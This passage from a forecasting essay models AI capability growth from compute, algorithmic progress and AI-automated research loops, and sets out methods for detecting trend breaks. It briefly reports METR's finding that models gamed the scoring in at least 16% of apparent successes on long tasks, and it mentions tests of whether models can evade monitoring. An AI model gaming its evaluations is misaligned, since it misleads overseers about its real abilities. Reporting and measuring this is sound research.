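This puts a 16-hour horizon in mid-2027. Leading models seem to have reached that level about a year earlier, since METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May 2026. No developer is known to have trained a model with that much compute by then. Either methods improved faster than 3.5-fold a year, or Grok 4 got less out of its compute than other models and is a poor starting point. METR's 95% interval for Grok 4's horizon is 48 to 235 minutes, which would give a horizon of anywhere from 7 to 35 hours in mid-2027.

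### How fast methods improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually treat it as the part of the improvement that compute doesn't explain, as Whitfill and colleagues did for their figure of 3.5 times a year. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold a year, which takes 17 times as much effective compute when ε is 0.454. Training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year, so better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of roughly 3.4 to 4.3. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate, which is more careful than this calculation, has a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times a year.

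Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, including those by Ho and colleagues (2024), Gundlach and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times |
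| Whitfill and colleagues | All of training, judged by time horizon | 3.5 times |
| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10 times |

The estimates vary partly because those for pretraining leave out reasoning methods and everything else developers do afterwards. The more recent figures are also less certain, because developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024.

The delay from a compute slowdown depends less on the size of the yearly gain from better methods than on whether that gain shrinks as compute growth slows. Going from 16 to 167 hours requires about 175 times as much effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, that takes 22 months. If both growth rates halve, it takes 45 months. If only compute growth halves, it takes 31 months.

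Whitfill and colleagues expect methods to slow down because researchers will have less compute for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another reason. If many new methods pay off mainly in very large training runs, a developer gains little from them until it has the compute for such runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

*capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T*

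T is training compute. Once methods have advanced further than compute, T is the smaller of the two, so capability equals T². Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of capability, however quickly researchers find new methods. This would hold even if AI could do all the research.

### Adding researchers to the model

Whitfill and colleagues' most questionable assumption is that only experimental compute improves methods. In an appendix they relax it by replacing E with a mix of compute and human labour:

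*research input = E^(1−α) × L^α*

L is the number of researchers, and α is about 0.67 for OpenAI, so a 1% increase in staff adds twice as much research input as a 1% increase in compute. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still drives training directly and staff numbers grow slowly. If a lab short of money also hires less, the reduction moves back towards 50%.

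Under this formula, labs can replace compute with labour fairly easily. If experiments, which need compute, are indispensable, adding researchers will help much less than the formula implies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their results were inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether researchers need larger experiments as the leading models get larger.

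OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more direct evidence that compute isn't the only limit. It reports a survey that asked OpenAI's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If their work depended only on compute, they wouldn't trade nearly a third of it for extra labour. The questions were hypothetical, but the researchers know how they use their compute.

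### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The labour extension counts only human researchers. If AI systems also do research, they could create a feedback loop in which better models find better methods, which then produce better models.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation of this loop. It starts from METR's time horizon trend and estimates when AI could replace a lab's whole coding staff. In the simulation, the trend slows if growth in compute, labour or data slows, and speeds up as AI automates research. The developers also let each doubling of the horizon become easier than the last, because they expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length.

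In the simulation, AI automates coding first and then "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Faster coding then helps less and less, because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some runs, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing people at nearly everything within months. In others, the acceleration fades until the lab gets more compute.

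With one developer's settings, the model's median date for fully automated coding was late 2030. The developer moved this to mid-2032, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. METR's *Notes* summarise a simpler, eight-parameter version by Thomas Kwa, which forecasts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. Both forecasts predate METR's November 2026 report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

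Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, reduce the loop to a condition that a forecaster can check. Progress in methods sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in compute or staff, if:

*return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per gain in methods > 1*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic progress divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic progress and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term is 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when methods improve by a factor of e (about 2.7). The condition therefore holds if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold for Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

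The current figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI saved engineers any time. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the average may understate the current gain.

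The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the largest models, and research effort still triples, each point has to add 18%. At Ho's tenfold rate, each point has to add only 7%, so the present 9% would be enough. Research effort may have grown more than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

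Naam considers the loop much weaker, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that the five-to-ten-times estimate could be wrong too.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may soon weaken. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the run's compute to 55% of the original, a 1.8-fold gain, and no further improvement to that stage can more than double the run's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, which would leave many parts of research with stages that AI does little to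 improve.

METR's recent tests fit that expectation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave models much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some of the work, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI's results are similarly uneven, with its agents succeeding on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

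In a July note on the economics paper, published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list these bottlenecks along with shortages of data and compute. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The same slowdown under each model

These models give very different answers about a compute slowdown. Call the left-hand side of Cunningham and colleagues' condition the loop strength. As long as it stays constant and below 1, their equations imply a simple long-run rule:

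*growth with the loop = growth without the loop ÷ (1 − loop strength)*

A loop strength of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, and one of 0.2 raises it by a quarter. If the loop is below the threshold, halving the growth of every input still halves the growth of capability, so the proportional rule holds. But if the loop strengthens while compute growth slows, it can hide the slowdown.

The table applies this to the increase from 16 to 167 hours. It assumes that AI research contributed nothing to the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, and that the loop starts at the same time as compute growth halves. In the rows with a loop, staff growth also halves.

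| Assumption | Horizon growth compared with before | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown and no loop | 100% | 24 months |
| Slowdown, only compute matters | 50% | 47 months |
| Slowdown, human researchers matter too | 55% | 43 months |
| Slowdown, loop strength 0.1 to 0.2 (Naam) | 56–63% | 38–43 months |
| Slowdown, loop strength 0.28 (AI doubles research productivity over 16 ECI points) | 70% | 34 months |
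| Slowdown, loop strength 0.56 (AI quadruples it) | 114% | 21 months |
| Slowdown, loop strength above 1 | Keeps rising | No fixed figure |

At a loop strength of 0.5, the feedback exactly cancels the slowdown, and a forecaster watching only the time horizon would see no change. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic suggests a value closer to 0.5 than to Naam's estimate, though the finding comes from a single company and AI research probably accounts for only part of the doubling. The figures in the table are long-run rates, so the timing of milestones would depend on how quickly the loop took effect.

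In the AI Futures simulation, the same slowdown matters most before AI can automate coding, because progress still depends heavily on compute. Later, a lab could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips if its AI has good research taste, but a lab whose AI only writes code faster would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

Compute still matters in every version, because AI systems that do research run on chips. If OpenAI's supply of compute grows half as fast, it can add fewer agents and fewer experiments, and the two compete for the same machines. Better models also lead to more compute, though more slowly, by bringing in revenue to pay for it. A forecaster who assumes rapid progress from AI systems doing research therefore shouldn't also assume that spending in 2029 or 2030 will stay at today's plans.

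Labs could settle much of this disagreement with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide R&D spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and how much compute each model took to train. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

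## Telling when the trend has changed

A trend break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. Forecasters can try to predict one from inputs before it appears in results, as Edelman and Ho did when they argued that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute. Detecting a break in existing results is a separate task, and the difficulty is telling the break apart from noise.

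Missing a change in the trend can cause as large an error as reacting to one that hasn't happened. Suppose the best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year and the true rate doubles. A forecaster who keeps the old line will be 14 points too low after a year, which equals a year of progress at the old rate. If the rate hasn't changed and the forecaster switches to a line twice as steep, the forecast will be 14 points too high after a year.

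### How Epoch AI looked for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the years since the first model in the series, and the other letters are constants.

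| Curve | Formula for the score | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Broken line | A straight line with at most one break | A change on a date that the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c × ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct^2 | Steady acceleration |
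| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Growth that keeps compounding |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t0 − t) | An infinite score on a finite date |

The time horizon doubles at regular intervals if its logarithm follows a straight line, and at ever shorter intervals if its logarithm follows an exponential curve.

Curves with more constants can nearly always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to judge how well each curve predicted later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later ones and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the fit and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. The main criterion was the average error on models released within six months of the last one in the fit.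 A longer gap would have been a harder test of forecasting, but these series are too short for many such tests.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with different selections of models, such as record-setters only or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also dropped data points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

The broken line needed an additional rule, because a break always improves the fit a little. In the discussion under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one commenter notes that a forecaster can always spend the extra constant on fitting the last model perfectly. Epoch AI therefore allowed a break only if it improved the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra constants:

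*BIC = n × ln(squared error ÷ n) + k × ln(n)*

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of constants, and the squared error is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. We prefer the line with the lower BIC. A broken line has two more constants than a straight one, the date of the break and the second slope. With 16 models, these add 2 × ln(16), or about 5.5, to the BIC, so the break has to cut the squared error by at least 29% to be worth including. With eight models it has to cut the error by at least 41%, and with a hundred by at least 9%.

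Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The reasoning split, which fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, predicted best across those three. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and is two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. These curves differ little over six months but greatly over five years, since one of them reaches infinity.

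The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on those conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in trend. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress in other areas may not have sped up.

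### Why breaks are hard to date and measure

Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had turned out to matter, so it knew where to split the data. In September 2024, a forecaster would have had to guess from a single data point that OpenAI's first reasoning model belonged on a new trend line. The cross-validation therefore probably overstates how well anyone could have used this curve in real time.

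The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which fitted the date to the data, found that the ECI grew 90% faster from April 2024 and the time horizon 40% faster from October 2024. April is five months before the first reasoning model came out. The fitted date may be imprecise, or developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning. Another commenter in the discussion of METR's trend favours the second explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming without reasoning at length.

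In its first report on time horizons, METR mentioned that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to between three and five months in 2024, but this was based on only six models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a later update in which the time horizons of newer models doubled about every 3.5 months. The early hint was right, but a forecaster who changed their trend line whenever six data points hinted at a change would often be wrong.

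Measurement error is especially large for the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is also 12 hours, corrected from about 14.5. The range from 5 to 61 hours is a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. One such measurement therefore can't show that the trend has changed.

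The 80% horizon is better for this purpose. Its range for the same models was 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, which is 1.7 doublings or about seven months of progress. METR also found that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the model had gamed the scoring. If newer models do this more often, the trend will look steeper than it is.

An acceleration can also come from the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model that puts many benchmarks on one scale:

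*benchmark score = σ(α × (C − D))*

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If α is 1, scores of 50%, 73% and 88% are equally spaced in capability. That spacing is a convention, and equal intervals may not represent equal amounts of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizon may therefore be a shared artefact, in which case the two measures don't corroborate each other. This objection matters little for predicting next year's ECI score, because the score did start rising faster, but it matters more for inferring that AI itself is improving twice as fast.

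### OpenAI's loss record as a test of forecasts from compute

The year 2026 is a good test of whether plans can predict a break in the trend. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly level from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and was much lower by GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain calculated that this was a sevenfold acceleration.

Under standard scaling laws, the loss should fall by less each year even if compute grows at a steady rate. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value by the same percentage, so as the gap gets smaller, so does the yearly fall.

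The flat years, when OpenAI improved its models mainly through reinforcement learning and reasoning, explain part of the contrast. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December. The figures compare the loss of OpenAI's models with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
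|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while the capability score rose by 22 points. The 2024 break therefore appears only in the capability score, so a forecaster should say which series a predicted break applies to.

OpenAI attributes the fall in loss in 2026 mostly to research and compute and a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. A rough calculation can test whether the compute was sufficient, and so whether announced compute could have predicted the fall. Suppose GPT-4 used ten times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, and that this lowered the loss from 0.99 to 0.91. Suppose also that pretraining methods then improved threefold a year for three and a half years, or 47-fold in total. The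 table shows what it would take to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, the level of the model that began producing important mathematics.

| Assumed floor of the loss | Effective compute needed, compared with GPT-4 | Physical compute needed, compared with GPT-4 | Physical compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 times | 3 times | 6 × 10^25 |
| 0.5 | 360 times | 8 times | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 0.6 | 760 times | 16 times | 3 × 10^26 |

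OpenAI had more than enough compute for any of these runs. The two Abilene buildings that were running in March 2026 could have performed about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. On these assumptions, the new loss is roughly what years of better methods and a moderately larger run should produce. It looks like a sudden break because OpenAI had previously put so little of its growing compute into pretraining.

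The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If GPT-4 used 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, the middle row rises to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than those two buildings could perform in 100 days. So a forecaster with good data on OpenAI's sites could have predicted that the loss would start falling again, but not how far it would fall. Epoch AI made this kind of forecast when it said it expected OpenAI's small final runs to be temporary.

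The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text for the test. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the curve. The newer one tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the same model would show a higher loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the loss improved more in the flat years than the curve shows, and the true acceleration is less than sevenfold.

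But the tokenizer can't explain the fall within 2026. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the GPT-5.6 Sol base model, so OpenAI isn't the only developer whose models now score far below GPT-4's 0.91. Anthropic's own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives some independent support. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a sharp drop for an unreleased model from November. A real acceleration in pretraining is the best explanation, though the factor of seven is much less certain than the direction.

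### Anthropic's acceleration, which chips did not explain

METR's study of Anthropic describes a different kind of break. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR judges overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also thinks causes other than AI research played a large role in late 2025.

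METR had unusually good evidence. It saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and surveys of staff, and it interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the acceleration comes from AI, which is what matters most to a forecaster.

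According to AP, METR also cautions that the speed-up may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Staff estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were true of the whole research process, progress should have sped up by much more than a factor of two.

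The size of the break depends on which models a forecaster includes. Mowshowitz writes that adding the latest internal models raised an estimate in one of Anthropic's model reports from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9 times. A forecaster using only public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the slope. A series based on release dates also records the progress in Mythos about four months late, because Anthropic held the model back from February to June, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

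METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so counting chips would not have predicted this acceleration. According to 机器之心, McCandlish has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. That is under a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4 a year earlier.

If scores start rising faster but compute growth hasn't changed, methods must have improved much faster. When training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. For scores to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow 182-fold a year (13.5 × 13.5), which requires methods to improve about 40-fold.

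| Speed of progress compared with before | Growth in effective compute per year | Improvement in methods per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 times | 3 times |
| 1.3 | 29 times | 6.5 times |
| 2 | 182 times | 40 times |
| 3 | 2,460 times | 550 times |

The last row is hard to believe. Either the top of METR's range is unlikely, or reinforcement learning now adds points with far less compute than the old relation between effective compute and scores implies.

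A broader set of inputs might have done better than training compute alone. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute. Spending also covers staff, experiments and AI agents. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

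Some signs were public before METR's report. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR that Anthropic's coding agents more than doubled its individual researchers' productivity. He inferred this from Anthropic's figures, which showed each contributor producing eight times as much code per day as before AI. Most forecasters still expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

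### Slower growth in everyday work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam objects that benchmark trends describe tidy tasks. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their AI agents complete the tasks that staff actually give them. The agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's correction for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates of these task lengths from ECI scores and METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer.

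A gap between real-work horizons and benchmark horizons isn't evidence that real-work horizons are growing more slowly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons double every 131 days like METR's, they reach any given length about 22 months after the benchmark does. Some gap was also expected, because METR times generally skilled people, and specialists in the particular field can be up to ten times faster.

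Naam's stronger evidence is that the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario would predict. That makes it hard to assume that acceleration on benchmarks carries over to a company's daily work. But five months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they give better models harder work of the same length, measured success will rise more slowly than the models' ability. For now, a forecaster should keep separate trend lines for benchmark tasks and everyday work, and apply METR's doubling only to the benchmark tasks.

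### Slowdowns that companies announce in advance

Policy can also cause a break, and the forecaster may know its date beforehand. In November OpenAI proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI didn't name a number for the first limit.

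Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to IT之家, his main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers might also rely more on reinforcement learning to avoid the limit, or game the measure. Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks such as the ECI with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to develop its successor.

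If the labs did adopt a loss limit, a forecaster should expect the loss curve to flatten but growth in capability scores to slow much less. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

Forecasters should sort policy announcements, like planned data centres, by how firm the commitment behind them is. For example, in an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But Anthropic told investors in its share offering document that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Fable 5.2 in November.

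The same document did disclose a delay of more than a month to one pretraining run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei added more detail on 30 November. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It also wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either start date. That is true, but a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in a share-offering document, so the disclosed delay deserves more weight than the essay.

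The effects of these voluntary measures are small compared with the errors in the data. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay sets progress back by about 1.6 ECI points, too little to see in the scores of one or two models. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days could matter more. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so at that pace its researchers would be working with models one or two generations behind the newest. For now, the proposal belongs in a forecast as a scenario with a probability.

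PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release while it tightened its security, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forecasters who assume that a lab starts its biggest run as soon as the chips are ready would miss such a pause. They should check whether the lab has also cut its orders for chips and buildings. If it hasn't, the compute will still be available when the pause ends, and the lab may catch up with the earlier trend.

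### Deciding whether to switch trend lines

A forecaster can prepare to judge whether the trend has changed by writing down the current trend line, its error and the gap that would count as a break. The error on a single model's score can be several points. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. If growth doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the leading model will be 3.5 points above the old line after three months, which is within the usual error for one model. After six months the gap will be 7 points, which is much harder to attribute to error. Epoch AI now calculates the ECI with a new statistical method that gives better-justified error estimates and allows direct comparisons between models, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

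Claude Mythos Preview shows why one model isn't enough to tell whether the trend has changed. Anthropic's trend line through eight earlier models rose by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, or 2.9 doublings, but METR's 80% horizon rose from about 1.5 to 4 hours, or only 1.4 doublings. Anthropic later released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored just one point above the old line, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence about the frontier either way.

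Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists explanations for the jump that call for different forecasts. Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors, or the result may have been noise, in which case the industry's earlier trend still holds. An unusually large increase in training compute would bring future progress forward once without changing the slope. If models had learned general skills for working as agents, or AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster, progress should stay faster. Todd thought faster research was not the explanation. METR later judged that AI research caused most of the acceleration it measured in October, which suggests that forecasters should keep considering explanations they have rejected.

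A practical procedure is:

1. Check whether the measurement changed. Look for a new tokenizer, corrected tasks, newly included internal models or more gaming of the scoring, and refit the old line on consistent data.
2. Use record-setting models only, and see whether they stay above the old line for about six months.
3. Compare a straight line with a broken one by BIC, and by how well each predicted models it hadn't yet seen.
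4. Look for the same change in a series with different weaknesses, such as the 80% horizon or success rates on real work.
5. Find the cause and decide whether it raises the level once or changes the growth rate. For a suspected change in compute, check which sites opened and what share of them went to training.
6. Give each line a probability, and update it whenever a new record arrives.

The BIC also helps with the last step. If a broken line has the lower BIC, a common approximation for the odds in its favour is:

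*odds = e^(difference in BIC ÷ 2)*

A difference of 4 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of a break, if the forecaster considered both lines equally likely beforehand. That assumption usually overstates the chance of a break. The main capability series have had one or perhaps two clear breaks in under five years, so a starting probability of about 15% for a break in any half-year is more reasonable. A difference of 4 then raises the probability to 57%, which is high enough to take the new line seriously but far too low to justify dropping the old one.

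| Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|
| One record far above the line, no known cause | Keep the old line |
| Six months of records above the line, cause unclear | Give both lines substantial weight |
| The same, with a second measure agreeing and a lasting cause | Switch, and keep the old line as a minority case |
| A lasting cause in the inputs, but no results yet | Add a break at the expected date, with a probability |
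| A cause that can happen only once | Raise the level and keep the old slope |

For Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, the evidence in December 2026 justifies giving the faster line most of the weight. The acceleration has lasted a year, and METR saw internal data that support a lasting cause. The case is weaker for the industry as a whole, because much of Anthropic's gain on public measures came from catching up, and weaker still for everyday work. Epoch AI's extension of the ECI line to the start of 2027 provides a check. If that line still holds, the next record has only about a one in twenty chance of exceeding 176, the top of the 90% interval.

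## Carrying the uncertainty through to the forecast

A forecast from plans multiplies several uncertain numbers, and a single final figure doesn't show how far off each of them could be. A forecaster can instead give each number a range, carry the ranges through the calculation, and finish with a probability for each possible result.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first, such as "if the lab builds 8 GW, its models will be able to do month-long tasks". An unconditional forecast also allows for the chance that the lab doesn't build 8 GW. Readers confuse the two because people often leave out the "if" when they repeat the forecast. Leaving it out usually makes progress look faster, since most of these conditions are that a plan succeeds.

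Forecasters can lose track of the condition too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the developers of the AI Futures simulation hadn't made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their documentation implied that the dates did, while some of the developers assumed they didn't. Their forecasts now describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who wants to predict actual dates has to add their own estimate of policy delays.

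A range can also be conditional on a scenario. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models developers would have trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. It gave about 10 in a conservative scenario, 30 if trends continued and 80 in an aggressive scenario, each with its own 80% interval. Those intervals cover uncertainty about chip prices, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models. They leave out uncertainty about investment and the number of models being trained, which distinguish the scenarios. A reader who took the middle scenario's interval as the full 80% range would be much too confident.

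A detailed story about the future comes true only if many conditions all hold. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. One of its authors, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely.

### Six layers of uncertainty

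| Layer | What the forecaster doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Completion | Which of the planned sites will open |
| Delay | How late they will be |
| Conversion | How much compute each gigawatt will provide |
| Division | How much of that compute will go to research and training |
| Link to capability | How much better models get with more compute |
| Model error | What the calculation leaves out or gets wrong |

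Forecasters often skip the last layer because no dataset gives its size. The best guide is how wrong similar models have been.

### A lab that plans to grow from 2 GW to 8 GW

Suppose a lab has 2 GW running and plans to have 8 GW in two years. Of the 6 GW it wants to add, 3 GW is firm, with an 85% chance of running by then, and 3 GW is speculative, with a 25% chance. Because these probabilities are for a fixed date, they account for both projects that are never completed and projects that are late.

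*expected capacity: 2 + 3 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.25 = 5.3 GW*

Suppose also that compute per watt improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that the time horizon of the lab's models has been doubling every 7 months while the lab's compute grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Under the proportional rule, the horizon's growth rate falls by the same percentage as compute's.

| | As planned | Expected |
|---|---|---|
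| Capacity after two years | 8 GW | 5.3 GW |
| Yearly growth in power | √(8 ÷ 2) = 2.0 times | √(5.3 ÷ 2) = 1.63 times |
| Yearly growth in compute | 2.0 × 1.4 = 2.8 times | 1.63 × 1.4 = 2.3 times |
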